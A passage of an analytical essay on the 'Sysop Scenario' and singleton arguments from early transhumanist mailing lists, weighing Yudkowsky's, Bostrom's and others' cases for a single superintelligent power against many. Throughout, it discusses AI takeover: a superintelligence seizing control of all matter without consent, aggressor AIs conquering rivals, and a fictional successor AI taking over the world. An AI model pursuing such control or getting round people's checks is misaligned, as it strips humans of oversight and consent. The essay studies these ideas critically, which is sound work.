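The list had discussed this in September 2000, after Leitl pointed out that there aren't that many atoms in the Solar System. Yudkowsky agreed that minds running a million or a billion times faster than ours might use up everything within the first few hours. He suggested that the Sysop require a minimum of resources for each child, enough to run a mind of reasonable size at a reasonable speed until the end of the universe.

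Atkins thought the danger was exaggerated for two reasons. Fast thinking doesn't speed up mining and transport, so nobody could process the whole Solar System in a few hours, and people with more interesting things to do have fewer children. The first reason holds for seizing new matter, since even light needs hours to cross the Solar System. But it doesn't apply to someone dividing matter they already own, because once that matter is computing hardware, a new copy is only data. The second may well be true of most people, but a single person who still wanted to reproduce would be enough to start the doubling.

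In a footnote to *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky turned the suggestion into a two-part rule. The Sysop divides the available mass among the six billion people alive at the singularity and tracks who owns what from then on. Anyone who creates a new citizen must transfer to it at least one "Minimum Living Space". This might be enough computing power for a transhuman to run at full speed and form new memories until mining probes return from Alpha Centauri, or until the Big Crunch, the final collapse of the universe that some cosmologists expected.

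Any fixed minimum eventually stops the doubling. If a Minimum Living Space were one tonne, a single share could support at most 4.5 × 10¹⁴ citizens, and equal splitting would end after 48 doublings, with about 1.6 tonnes each. The rule lets people reproduce as fast as they like until they reach the limit. After that, a new citizen needs matter from someone who has some to spare.

How much is enough depends heavily on which of Yudkowsky's dates one chooses. Alpha Centauri is a little over four light-years away, so the probes could return after about nine years, or nine million years of experience for a mind running a million times faster than ours. The other date, the Big Crunch, is unlikely ever to come, because astronomers had found in 1998 that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. If it never comes, no finite supply of matter would be enough for a mind to keep forming new memories.

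The rule guarantees everyone a minimum, but not equality. With a one-tonne minimum, someone who never reproduced could own several hundred trillion times as much as a citizen whose ancestors kept splitting. Anyone created a day after the division would have no claim of their own, only what their creators gave them. Yudkowsky offered the rule only to show that the problem of reproducing into poverty "three subjective seconds after the Singularity" could be solved, and he acknowledged that computing power might be so abundant that nobody would need the rule.

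### A prediction, not a design goal

Yudkowsky insisted that the programmers of a Friendly AI would not get to decide whether there was a Sysop, or even whether a Sysop was a good idea. In his terms, the scenario is a subgoal, something the AI pursues only because of what it expects to follow from it. If the facts turned out differently, an AI with the same values would do something else.

He explained this kind of dependence with an imaginary planet where people fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Both parties want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller with the goal of reducing accidents can find out which side to use, so its programmers don't need to choose a party.

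He had not always put it this way. In March 2000 he wrote of a seed AI "with Sysop instructions", which he thought someone could realistically create before 2015, and he wanted people to deploy a Sysop as soon as they had one. Later that year, he responded to worries that an AI might misread the "Sysop Instructions". He expected programmers to encounter such misunderstandings much earlier in the AI's development, when they tried to teach it to count to three. As late as 18 September he described his proposal as building a Sysop "instructed to be friendly".

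The argument on the list helped change the project. On 14 September, during the exchange with Atkins, Yudkowsky conceded that he needed to stop what he was doing and write a web page about Friendly AI. An unfinished version was online by January 2001. When Jim Fehlinger suggested in March that a Sysop might be programmed to shut itself down one day, Yudkowsky replied, "Programmed? No, not programmed." He now thought of a Sysop as a Friendly superintelligence that had made a decision.

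He called the scenario a side issue but devoted many pages to it because he treated it as a stress test. Engineers who want a safe bridge assume that heavy trucks will cross it. Similarly, an AI that remains Friendly with power over the whole Solar System would probably remain Friendly in charge of a city's traffic, but the reverse might not hold. The scenario also made it obvious how much depended on getting Friendliness right.

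Many readers missed the distinction between Friendliness and the Sysop. In *Re:fluffy funny or hungry beaver?*, Michael Roy Ames (2002) complained that critics had "mentally 'married'" the two. He described Friendliness as a design that people meant to build, and the Sysop as one speculation among "kajillions" and a great plot device for a novel. He partly blamed *Creating Friendly AI* for presenting them so close together. But he also wrote that a Friendly AI would do nothing without the consent of the humans involved. Yudkowsky's third step breaks that rule, because the Sysop covers the Earth with its machines before it offers anyone a choice.

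The distinction matters for the programmers because they don't write a Sysop into the code, so the AI can reach a different conclusion if Yudkowsky's reasoning is wrong. It is less reassuring to someone who dreads living under a Sysop, because Yudkowsky thought the AI he wanted to build would probably create one, and the programmers would still be choosing the values that led it to do so.

He did list several claims that would lead a Friendly AI to create many independent civilizations instead. One is that no single entity can be trusted with power, and another is that it is unsafe to put all your eggs in one basket. A third is that people who simply hate Sysops would suffer more from having one than the victims of cruel communities would suffer without one. He called every claim on the list factual, but no experiment could settle another of them, that it is morally unacceptable to impose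 any one underlying moral rule. In March 2000 he had believed that a sufficiently intelligent mind could see the objectively correct moral decisions, which would make moral questions factual. A reader who doesn't share that belief has to ask whose morality the AI would use to decide.

Yudkowsky predicted a Sysop because he saw two dangers in a world of many powers. He thought that sooner or later one of them would attack the rest, and that a community with perfect defences could torture its own inhabitants without anyone being able to stop it. He wrote that he would no longer have a reason to expect a Sysop if someone showed that neither danger existed, or that a Sysop wouldn't help.

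## Why did they expect one power rather than many?

Yudkowsky described the two dangers of a world with many powers while criticizing *Diaspora*, Greg Egan's novel about independent communities that live in peace without a higher authority.

### The polises of *Diaspora*

*Orphanogenesis*, the opening chapter of Egan's novel (1997), introduces Konishi polis in the year 2975, a lattice of molecular switches two hundred metres under the Siberian tundra. Cables and satellites connect it to the rest of the Coalition of Polises and to probes around every planet. Outside the polises, robots with human-like minds live in space, and biological people have kept the Earth.

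The polises differ a great deal. Konishi's citizens care mainly about mathematics and philosophy. They grow their children from digital seeds, while many other polises assemble new minds from standard parts. Each polis has a charter that sets out its aims, and a citizen who no longer agrees with it can move elsewhere.

The novel gives some reasons for the peace. Citizens need very little matter to run any virtual world they like, so most of them see no point in colonizing the galaxy, and the robots seem to have agreed long ago to leave the Earth to its biological inhabitants. Yudkowsky still complained that Egan never explains why being free, immortal and rich has stopped everyone from fighting, when "it only takes one aggressor to make a war". He also pointed out that the novel contains no superintelligences. To test whether such a world could last with them, he imagined that every new seed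 AI became the operating system of its own polis, so that people could choose which definition of Friendliness to live under.

His case against this arrangement has five premises:

1. Many different groups will eventually be able to create a superintelligence.
2. A few of the results will want to conquer their neighbours or torture their own inhabitants.
3. If attack is easier than defence, one conqueror will destroy the rest.
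4. If defence is easier than attack, nobody can rescue the people inside a cruel polis.
5. A single power that controlled all the matter beforehand could prevent both.

Yudkowsky supported the first premise with an argument about computing power. He pictured the intelligence needed to build an AI as a high line that slowly falls as computers improve. Below it is a row of peaks, one for each of the best current projects, and AI arrives when the line touches the highest peak. The line then keeps falling until any good programmer could build an AI, and with enough computing power someone might create one by accident. This is plausible unless somebody prevents it, for example with a Sysop.

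### The deck of cards

Yudkowsky illustrated the danger of conquest with a list of fifteen AIs in order of arrival. Twelve are good, two are "evil solipsists", which do their harm in private, and the fifteenth is an "evil aggressor". He compared the sequence to turning over a deck of cards, where anyone who keeps going will reach the ace of spades.

A deck has exactly one ace of spades, which must turn up by the 52nd card, but nobody knows how many aggressors there will be. In a better model, each new superintelligence independently has the same probability *p* of being an aggressor, so the chance of no aggressors among the first *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

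| Superintelligences created | No aggressor if *p* = 0.1% | No aggressor if *p* = 1% | No aggressor if *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 60% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.6% |
| 500 | 61% | 0.7% | almost zero |

If each superintelligence has a 1% chance of being an aggressor, the chance that at least one is an aggressor passes one half at the 69th. Yudkowsky gave no probabilities, but he also thought the danger grew with numbers. If computing power became so plentiful that a project could win by neglecting Friendliness, he thought humanity might survive ten leading AI projects, "but not a hundred". A risk of about 5% per project would fit that remark.

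The table depends heavily on the assumption that the draws are independent. If everyone instead copied one design with a 1% chance of being secretly hostile, the chance of no aggressor would be 99%, whether people made ten copies or five hundred. In the other 1% of cases, every copy would be an aggressor. Builders might also learn from experience. If each new superintelligence were 1% less likely to be an aggressor than the one before, starting from 1%, the chance of never meeting an aggressor would level off at about 37%, however many superintelligences people built. The risk could instead rise as AI became easier to build and less careful people joined in, which is what Yudkowsky expected.

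Inspection could also lower the risk, and Egan's Konishi uses a form of it. The program that creates new citizens usually can't predict what an untried change will do to a mind without growing that mind, so it watches the mind develop and stops the process at the first sign of trouble, before the mind becomes self-aware. But Konishi inspects only the minds it creates itself, whereas in Yudkowsky's sequence nobody can inspect a stranger's superintelligence before it starts.

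The sequence also leaves out any joint defence. When the aggressor arrives, twelve good superintelligences have had a head start and presumably have more matter and better technology. Wei Dai made a similar point in 2002 about waves of space colonists. A later wave might set out with better technology, but the earlier settlers could have developed the same technology by the time it arrived, and they would have the defender's advantage. One late aggressor could destroy everybody only if attack were so much easier than defence that a small newcomer could beat larger, older opponents together. Yudkowsky noted that no existing shield can withstand a direct hit from a nuclear weapon, but he admitted that at the limits of technology "it could go either way".

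In fact, his aggressor swallows only the people in the Solar System who are not already behind the "impregnable defenses" of an existing superintelligence, and the sequence ends because nobody outside those defences is left to build another superintelligence. This version is easier to defend than the third premise, since it assumes only that a superintelligence can overpower ordinary people. But it also calls for a smaller remedy, because the twelve good superintelligences could extend their defences to everyone who wanted protection, without any of them ruling the others.

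Strong defenses may not be enough if someone can destroy the universe without attacking anyone in particular. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay about governing space, gives the example of false vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would destroy all particles inside a bubble expanding at the speed of light. Nobody knows whether physics allows a civilization to start one. If it does, recklessness in a single star system would be enough to cause the disaster. Forethought considers a failure of some kind inevitable across billions of galaxies, each with millions of star systems. That is at least 10¹⁵ systems, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in each would mean about a million failures.

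The Sysop is itself a card from the deck. If every superintelligence has a 1% chance of being an aggressor, the safest course is to draw one card and let it prevent further draws, because the risk stays at 1%. But in March 2000 Yudkowsky had guessed that the Sysop might have only a 30% chance of working. If that was right, and later superintelligences were hostile only 1% of the time, a world of many powers would be safer until about the 120th superintelligence. That combination is unlikely, since people who fail 70% of the time on the first attempt would probably not succeed 99% of the time on the next hundred. Still, the deck-of-cards argument favors a single power only if the first superintelligence is about as trustworthy as the ones it prevents.

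### The hell polis

Yudkowsky called a cruel polis with perfect defences a "hell polis", and thought it was an even worse problem than an aggressor. Its ruling class could create and torture "countless trillions" of conscious victims.

Hell polises accumulate, because one of them doesn't end the sequence as an aggressor would. If 1% of polises are cruel, a civilization of 500 polises would have about five, and one of 50,000 would have about 500. Some of the objections to the deck of cards therefore have less force here. Good neighbours' ability to defend themselves against any attack doesn't help someone inside a cruel polis, and neither does the right to leave, which protects Egan's citizens, if the rulers control the exits.

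The same problem arises on the scale of a single mind in Konishi, where nobody may help an insane citizen without the citizen's consent. Egan calls this the price of autonomy. A reader can agree with Egan about the citizen without accepting the hell polis, because its victims never asked their rescuers to leave them alone.

The argument is weaker where defence is strong but not perfect. Suppose an attacker needs ten times a defender's strength to win, and all polises are equally strong. No polis can conquer another alone, but ten acting together can break open a cruel one. Polises could then manage both of Yudkowsky's dangers without a Sysop, provided enough of them were willing to act and no aggressor became ten times as strong as the others. His dilemma leaves out this middle range, though nobody knows whether advanced technology would fall within it.

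Forethought doubts that the neighbours would act. If an aggressor conquered an inhabited galaxy, those in nearby galaxies might not find out for millions of years, and each would prefer to strengthen its own defences and leave the fighting to others. Within the Solar System, news takes only hours, so delay wouldn't be a problem, but the reluctance to fight would remain.

Another possibility is to prevent a hell polis from forming. Forethought proposes that every probe leaving the Solar System should carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligence strong enough to overpower anything in the colony the probe founds. It would enforce a short code that protects property and forbids destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. It would also stop any new probe from leaving without a copy of the nightwatchman. Even with no capital and no central mind, the copies would be a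 singleton by Bostrom's definition if they all acted on the same code and nobody could remove them. The hell polis is an argument for common rules that nobody can escape, but enforcing those rules might not require one enormous mind.

The nightwatchmen raise the same problem as the deck of cards. If they are all identical, a single bug could give every colony a bad ruler. Using different designs avoids this, but each extra design adds another chance of a flaw. With ten designs, each with an independent 1% chance of being defective, there is about a 10% chance that at least one is defective. Forethought accepts this trade-off. It says it would probably oppose its own plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman could enforce only the narrow code, and a Sysop's supporters need the same kind of guarantee.

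### The first-mover argument

Both dangers are reasons to want a single power. Its supporters argued that there would be one because a hard takeoff would be so fast. The first seed AI would become superintelligent before any other project reached the starting point, and could then stop the others from ever reaching it. Bostrom wrote that an agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use that lead to keep rivals from catching up, especially in the technologies that mattered for its own security.

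The length of the takeoff is therefore crucial. In September 1998 Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that the singularity would come "somewhere between one hour and one year" after the first AI with transhuman scientific ability. In 2001 he still took the short end of that range seriously. He proposed that any self-improving program should have a counter that halts it after 50,000 improvements its programmers haven't looked at, about fifty days' normal work. He wrote that the counter should check after every improvement, because a lot could happen in an hour.

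A simple model shows how much depends on where in that range the answer lies. Suppose that *n* projects are trying to build a seed AI, each with the same constant chance of succeeding, and that one project alone would take *M* years on average. Once the first has succeeded, the chance that a second succeeds within *t* years is 1 − e^(−(*n*−1)*t*/*M*). With eleven projects and an average of ten years each, the average gap between the first success and the second is one year. If the takeoff lasts an hour, the chance that a second project succeeds before it ends is about 1 in 9,000. If it lasts a year, the chance is 63%. With a hundred and one projects, the average gap is about five weeks.

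The model leaves out learning between projects, which would shorten the gaps. In a 2008 exchange collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson listed what makes the best competitor pull far ahead of the rest. For example, early wins might make later wins easier, or success might depend on a few crucial design choices. Leaked information, shared standards and dependence on other firms' products all reduce the gap. He observed that our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, while the inventors of farming and industry gained much less of an advantage. He attributed their smaller advantage mainly to information leaking more easily.

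Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better tools for building computers. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public the first mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought that if a head start in self-improving tools could let a small group take over the world, Engelbart's should have come close. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that powerful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community.

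Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's factors and added several, including "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's results feed back into its own improvement. He thought this helped to explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart hadn't. Engelbart's tools sped up some of his team's work, but the team still had to think with the same brains, whereas a seed AI would improve its own mind. Hanson was not convinced that AIs would build on their own successes any more than human teams do. Engelbart's case shows that self-improving tools are not enough by themselves, but it is weaker evidence about a machine that can replace the whole team.

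Evidence about leads had improved by 2025 and 2026, as several companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, kept releasing models of similar ability within months of one another. This is closer to Hanson's world of leaky information than to a lone project that nobody else can follow. It doesn't settle the question, because a lead of a few months could matter much more once AI does the research itself.

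In August 2025, the researchers Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated that if AI took over AI research, there was about a 60% chance that software improvements would produce more than three years of progress in less than one, and about a 20% chance that they would produce more than ten. Suppose that a rival is three months behind when the leader's progress accelerates. If progress becomes three times as fast, then by the time the rival reaches the point where the acceleration began, the leader will be ahead by nine months of progress at the old pace. If it becomes ten times as fast, the lead will be two and a half years. A lead of two and a half years might be decisive, but nine months probably would not be unless the leader could quickly turn it into physical power. These estimates make a first-mover victory possible, but far less certain than it would be with a takeoff of an hour.

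Rivals might also interfere before the leader finishes. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses a strategy paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Mowshowitz wrote that the approach of superintelligence is an existential threat to the power of everyone who isn't developing it. States that believe this have a strong reason not to wait and see who wins.

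A close race can still end with one power. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from April 2025, the American and Chinese projects are months apart. The AIs on the two sides jointly design a successor that is supposed to keep a treaty between them, and it ends up in control of the world. The story isn't evidence, but it shows how a singleton could arise even if the first-mover argument is wrong.

A race could also favor less careful projects. Yudkowsky wanted a leading project to be able to slow its AI down during takeoff so that its programmers could catch up, which he called a "controlled ascent". He acknowledged that the delay would have to be short compared with the usual differences in speed between projects, or a less careful rival would overtake. He expected Friendliness to take at most a tenth as much programming effort as the rest of the AI, so he thought careful builders would lose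 little time. If he was wrong, the project most likely to finish first would be one that had skipped this work, and the first AI would be worse than average.

The first-mover argument also fits awkwardly with the deck of cards, which assumes that latecomers are dangerous. If a head start is decisive, an aggressor who arrives fifteenth will lose. Supporters of the Sysop could reply that their case holds either way, because either the first superintelligence takes control or a later one eventually attacks. But this leaves out a world in which a newcomer can grow strong enough to survive but never strong enough to defeat the others combined.

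### Bostrom's case for a singleton

Bostrom's 2005 paper gives broader reasons, and most of them don't depend on AI. It lists four problems that a world with many independent powers may be unable to solve:

- **Arms races.** New weapons, including ones based on nanotechnology, could cause enormous destruction or extinction. The race is expensive even if war never comes.
- **A race to colonize space.** This is the wasteful race in Hanson's model.
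- **Extreme inequality.** One state, group or person might gain a decisive technological advantage and use it to harm everyone else or take most of the resources.
- **Bad evolution.** Competition might favour forms of life that nobody would want the future to belong to.

The arms race is the clearest case. Two powers may both prefer to disarm, yet each keeps building because it can't be sure the other will stop. An agency above them could check both and punish cheating. Forethought gives a similar example involving trade. Someone on Earth and someone in the Andromeda galaxy agree that each will run computations the other values. If the one in Andromeda cheats, the one on Earth won't find out for about two million years, and will have kept the bargain all that time for nothing. A common enforcer at both ends would solve this.

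The third problem is different because, as Bostrom admits, a group with a decisive advantage might itself become a singleton. He argues that a singleton created beforehand, by wider agreement, could have shared the benefits more fairly. This is an argument for one singleton over another, and against simply waiting for the first mover.

Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* that only a singleton could prevent long-term disaster if evolutionary competition naturally led in a bad direction. He saw no strong reason to think it would or wouldn't.

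All four are reasons for wanting a singleton, but people often fail to create institutions that would benefit them. Bostrom suggests that support could grow as the problems become more obvious, perhaps after a catastrophe. The League of Nations and the United Nations were both founded after world wars that killed tens of millions of people, but neither came close to being a singleton. Distrust keeps states from handing their weapons to a common authority, just as it keeps them from disarming.

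Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that a singleton will eventually form, which he considered "more likely true than not". The hypothesis rests partly on a historical trend toward larger political organizations. People once lived in bands of hunter-gatherers, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and they now also have regional alliances and international bodies. If the trend continued, it would lead to a single organization for the whole world.

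The trend is real over thousands of years, but the recent record is mixed. The United Nations had 51 members at its founding in 1945 and 191 in 2005, largely because empires broke up. The last step could also be harder than the earlier ones, because states often grew in response to enemies who were growing too, and a nearly united world would have no outside enemy to push it the rest of the way.

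Bostrom thought that better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control and AI would make a singleton easier to create. Cryptography might make it harder, especially for a singleton that relied on strong central control, because people could hide more of their lives and business. Encryption would hinder a world government that tapped cables much more than a Sysop, because a power that runs the computer can usually read a message before the sender encrypts it.

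The hypothesis is also easier to satisfy than it sounds, because it sets no deadline. If a singleton had only a 1% chance of forming in each century, one would probably have formed within 69 centuries, as long as civilization survived and its parts stayed within reach of one another. A singleton that later collapsed would still count. Bostrom thought that a singleton might last forever if its surveillance and other security technologies could stop every challenge from within. Suppose instead that singletons sometimes break up, and that in each century the probability of one forming is *s* and the probability of an existing one breaking up is *d*. The world would then spend a fraction *s*/(*s* + *d*) of its time under a singleton, which is half if the two probabilities are equal.

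Bostrom's estimate is therefore reasonable for the very long run, but it can't be used to predict what will happen in the days after the first superintelligence appears.

### How many people expected a single power?

Subscribers to the lists never all agreed that there would be a single power. In 1998 Bostrom said only that he suspected there might not be several independent competitors after the singularity. On 20 September that year Mitchell Porter, an Australian subscriber, announced that he had discovered what would really happen by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin, which came up in favour of the singleton thesis. Two years later, when people on the Extropians list were already arguing over the Sysop Scenario, Ben Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* still described the movement as one that wanted to get rid of governments.

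Support for a single power was strongest at the Singularity Institute. In August 2001 Brian Atkins wrote that all matter must eventually come under somebody's control, and that he didn't want to spend his life guarding against everyone who couldn't be trusted with nanotechnology and AI. He argued that one Blight would be enough to wipe everyone out, and asked others, "What is the stable state if not Sysop or total death?"

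The question assumes that only stable futures are worth considering. A world of many powers with a 0.1% chance of destroying itself each century would not be stable, but it would last 100,000 years on average. That would not satisfy someone who hoped to live forever, as many on the lists did, but it would leave a long time to find something better.

Anders Sandberg proposed a world that keeps changing and recovering from its disasters. He objected that Atkins's framing of the choice closed off further analysis and assumed that certain technologies cause instant and total devastation, so that the only safe policy is to let as few beings as possible handle them. Atkins said he did not think the question was settled. He was eager to find a better solution but had not seen one, and he did not count "gambling" as a solution. He wrote that a Sysop would let people have dangerous technologies and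 only stop them from using those technologies against others. He also wrote that surviving the nuclear age so far did not guarantee survival once six billion individuals had far greater powers. He added that the institute had removed nearly all mentions of the Sysop from its website months before and now talked about a "Transition Guide" instead.

By December 2001 Yudkowsky was claiming less for the scenario. He told the list that believing in the singularity did not commit anyone to believing in a Sysop. He allowed that everyone might be safe with unrestricted technology, for reasons nobody could yet understand. If not, he argued, a Sysop was at least one comprehensible answer to the threat of war between transhumans, so nobody could call the problem unsolvable. This position is much easier to defend than Atkins's choice between a Sysop and death, because it requires showing only that a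 Sysop would solve the problem, not that nothing else would.

Two of Wei Dai's four categories had rival powers at the top, though he saw no convincing argument for any of the four. One reason he gave for peace between rivals was that defence might be much easier than attack, but that would also make a hell polis safe from its neighbours. Dai did not discuss what would happen to the people inside one.

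## Does the substrate have to be a mind?

Several proposals kept the Sysop's universal enforcement but dropped the ruling mind. They suited the Extropians, who favored spontaneous order. According to *The Politics of Transhumanism*, their magazine ran More's "Order Without Orderers" and an essay by Morrow on "Privately Produced Law" in 1991. Privately produced law was the economist David Friedman's idea that private firms could supply law without a state.

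### Active shields and nanarchy

Drexler had proposed a mindless enforcer in *Engines of Creation*. He suggested spreading defensive nanomachines through the environment to destroy dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells destroy bacteria. He called this an "active shield", to distinguish it from a fixed wall. Because intelligent enemies would design the threats, the shield's builders would have to develop both attacks and defences in the laboratory until they found a defence that reliably won.

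Such a shield has to act without waiting for orders. Drexler imagined a replicator that copies itself every 1,000 seconds. After an hour there are about a dozen, and after ten hours there are more than 68 billion. A shield already in place can deal with a dozen, but if it had to wait for a committee to meet the next morning, it would act too late.

The shield's rule is to destroy any machine that makes unauthorized copies of itself, so it has to tell those machines apart from bacteria and everything else that reproduces. If it gets this wrong, it has the reach and the weapons to do what grey goo would have done. The novelist John Robert Marlow (2004) found the concept "seemingly suicidal".

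*Lexicon of Terms*, a transhumanist glossary, defines "blue goo" as nanomachines that protect against grey goo and might also enforce the law. It defines "nanarchy", a term it credits to the computer scientist Mark S. Miller, as automatic law enforcement by nanomachines or robots without any human control. A "nanarchist", however, is someone who evades government control to use nanotechnology.

The encyclopedia of Orion's Arm, a shared science-fiction setting, has a longer entry by Miller (2001). In it, a nanarchy enforces certain policies on its inhabitants and blocks any attempt to overthrow it, or to reprogram it "outside of allowed channels". Whoever controls an allowed channel can change the law for everyone, and so becomes the kind of ruler that nanarchy was meant to do without. If there are no allowed channels, the law can never be changed.

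In August 1999 Ken Meyering asked the Extropians list whether the "robotic nanopolice" would follow simple principles or "elaborate encyclopedias of convoluted laws". He thought it would be hard to resist the shortcut of removing warfare directly from people's brains. He also expected the military to make the decision with the help of a few hundred scientists, without involving the public. So even a system without a ruler could begin with a small group choosing everyone's rules. In the same discussion, Robert Bradbury mentioned the idea that a nanomachine might take itself apart when it detected someone cooling or X-raying it. That would prevent criminals from learning its weaknesses, but also citizens from checking what it did.

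Another subscriber, Terry Donaghe, had wondered in December 1998 whether government would have any point once people could wear shields of "utility fog", a swarm of tiny linked robots that would surround its owner and protect them from most physical harm. A personal shield needs no common law, because it serves only one person. But it works only if defence is stronger than attack, and it cannot help a prisoner who never had one.

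In August 2001 Sandberg told Brian Atkins that an article about nanarchy in *Extropy* had already covered many of the arguments about the Sysop. He was probably thinking of Drexler's "Automated police & defense", which John Filiss's essay *Uploading* lists as pages 32 to 39 of issue 12, from 1994. Atkins didn't think he had seen it and asked for a link. The magazine had stopped appearing in 1996, after 17 issues, according to Reboil's *Extropy*.

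### How much an enforcer has to know

Sandberg also raised two objections of his own that apply to any universal enforcer, with or without a mind. He argued that some threats are probably undecidable, meaning that no finite computation can establish whether they are dangerous. An enforcer would then have to either let some of them through or forbid everything it can't prove safe, which would confine humanity to a small part of what it could become. He also argued that the enforcer might run into a threat while searching for threats, which could wipe out people who would have survived if it had let them spread out.

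The first step of this argument has good mathematical support. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. The same is true of whether a program will ever perform some forbidden action. But Sandberg's argument applies only to an enforcer that has to predict what programs will do, and an enforcer doesn't always have to. An ordinary operating system can't predict whether a program will try to write into another program's memory, so it blocks the attempt when it happens.

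Waiting is enough when the harm happens in one recognizable step, such as crossing a border, but it fails when every step is innocent by itself. In a fraud, for example, the victim willingly opens each letter and makes each payment.

Sandberg's other objection was that an overseer would have to process about as much information as the whole society, and because it would then be a large part of that society, it would also have to watch itself. Suppose that oversight takes a fraction *k* of the processing it watches. One unit of ordinary processing needs *k* units of oversight, which need *k*² more, and so on, for a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*). Oversight then uses a share *k* of all the society's computing, which is trivial if *k* is 0.01 but nine tenths of the total if *k* is 0.9.

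Sandberg's picture of a society that spends most of its resources monitoring itself therefore requires *k* to be more than one half. A controller that checked only what crossed the borders between people's property could manage with much less, though one that also looked for torture inside every home might not. This favours the mindless enforcer, but only because it would attempt less.

### Unix Reality and ontotechnology

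Gordon Worley's alternative to the Sysop, Unix Reality, is named after the Unix operating system. On a Unix computer, "root" is the account that has permission to do anything, and a human administrator normally controls it. In Unix Reality, as Yudkowsky described it in December 2001, "root" is not a conscious process. The underlying world follows definite rules, and nobody is there to enforce them selectively.

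Unix gives a rough idea of how this could work. Every file has an owner and a record of who may read, change or run it. When a program tries to change a file, the system checks the record and either allows or blocks the change, without evaluating the reason for it. If matter worked the same way, a stranger's laser beam would stop at the wall of a house unless the owner had allowed it through.

People could check a controller like this before they switched it on. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a mathematical proof that seL4, a small operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, meets its specification. Nobody has a comparable proof for a mind. But such a proof can't show that the specification matches what people wanted, and for a controller of all matter, writing a specification that does would be the hard part.

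Being unconscious is also different from following fixed rules. The AI systems of 2026 plan, learn and guess at people's intentions, though nobody knows whether they are conscious. An unconscious controller could therefore have all of a Sysop's judgement, and could also misjudge as a Sysop could. Whether it interprets its rules or only applies them matters more to the people living under it than whether it is conscious.

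A controller that only applied them might not be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, because it could be perfectly secure yet unable to solve a global problem its designers hadn't foreseen.

Michael Anissimov's "ontotechnology" would put the rules deeper still. In Yudkowsky's summary, the first Friendly superintelligence makes "some quiet adjustments to the laws of physics", after which nobody can hurt anyone without their consent. No known physics allows this. A law about consent would also be unlike any known law of nature. Physical laws relate quantities such as mass, charge and distance, which can be the same for a knife in a surgeon's hand as for one in an attacker's. Whether the person under the knife has consented depends on what they understood and wanted. A law that responded to consent would need some way of reading minds, so it would effectively be a Sysop.

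### The argument over names

Yudkowsky discussed these alternatives because Damien Broderick had been looking for a better word than "Sysop". Broderick had suggested "Prefect", not quite seriously, and was amused that it is an anagram of "perfect". He also suggested "Monitor", "Custodian", "Protector" and "Steward", which he thought was perhaps the least offensive, although he found the idea itself "rather offensive however it's parsed".

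Yudkowsky replied on SL4 and, at Broderick's request, forwarded the reply to the Extropians on 6 December 2001. He argued that a discussion should start with a morally neutral name for the hypothesis. Otherwise, he said, people who expect offensive consequences will choose a word that reminds them of those consequences, and the word will take the place of an argument. Most of Broderick's names implied the political and moral authority that some humans have over others. Yudkowsky thought only "Protector" might be usable, because it leaves open how the protector works and what its motives are.

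This is a fair complaint, but "Sysop" isn't neutral either. The original sysops were people, and they could throw anyone they disliked off their bulletin boards. Yudkowsky had also taken over a word, "singularitarian". When Broderick remarked that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had "appropriated" it, Yudkowsky answered that its inventor, Mark Plus, had given permission, and that it now meant someone who worked for the singularity rather than merely expected it.

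He also claimed that humans have "a phobia of minds". He wrote that the fear is justified when the minds are human, but that we extend it to all minds because our ancestors never met any other kind. People who look at Unix Reality see physical rules and no minds, and conclude that they are probably safe. When they look at the Sysop Scenario, they imagine the most powerful tribal chief possible and expect it to boss them around. He therefore considered Worley's version psychologically superior but less plausible. He didn't explain in that message why he thought it less plausible, but in 2000 he had told Bokov that the controller needed superintelligence.

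Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence's motives could be "just as solid and impartial as physical law". If it had no interest in your sex life, your sex life might as well be happening too far away for any signal to reach it. He listed a Sysop, Unix rules and altered physics as possible reasons why nobody could hurt anyone without their consent. He then asked what difference it made which was true, "except to human psychology".

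If the Sysop's motives were that firm, Yudkowsky would be right that its inhabitants were just as safe. But they would have much weaker grounds for believing it. Centuries of experiments support the conservation of momentum, whereas nobody could test how a superintelligence behaves with power over the Solar System until it had that power. There is also a reason to fear minds that doesn't depend on tribal chiefs. A mind with slightly wrong goals will look for ways around obstacles, unlike a badly written rule, which stays as it is. Yudkowsky conceded that if the Sysop were a human mind, part of the proposal would be "actively dangerous". His case therefore rests on a difference between human and artificial minds that he expected but couldn't demonstrate.

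Some people object even to impersonal limits. *Lexicon of Terms* records the view, which Morrow described in 1990, that people should try to void all limits on their freedom, including the laws of nature.

### One act, with and without consent

In his question, Yudkowsky assumes that a Sysop, a set of fixed rules and altered physics could all enforce the same rule. They might not be able to if the rule depends on consent. Suppose a friend erases an uploaded widow's memories of her husband. The same change to her memory is a treatment if she agreed to it and one of the crimes a Sysop is supposed to prevent if she didn't.

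A fixed rule has to define consent in advance. The simplest definition would be a digital signature that only the widow can produce, on a document that names the friend and the memories. The rule's designers would soon want to add a waiting period, a ban on signing under threat, and a list of facts that the friend must disclose. But "threat" is no easier to define than "consent", so each addition needs its own definition, and the result is Meyering's encyclopedia. Superintelligent inhabitants could keep looking for a case the designers had missed, and one who found it could exploit it every time.

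A mind can check more than the signature. It might notice that the friend has lied, or that the widow signed in the first week of her grief. But it then has to decide how much she must understand for her consent to count, and nobody fully understands in advance what it is like to lose a large part of their memory. It might also know which wording of the question would make her say yes, so even asking her would influence her answer.

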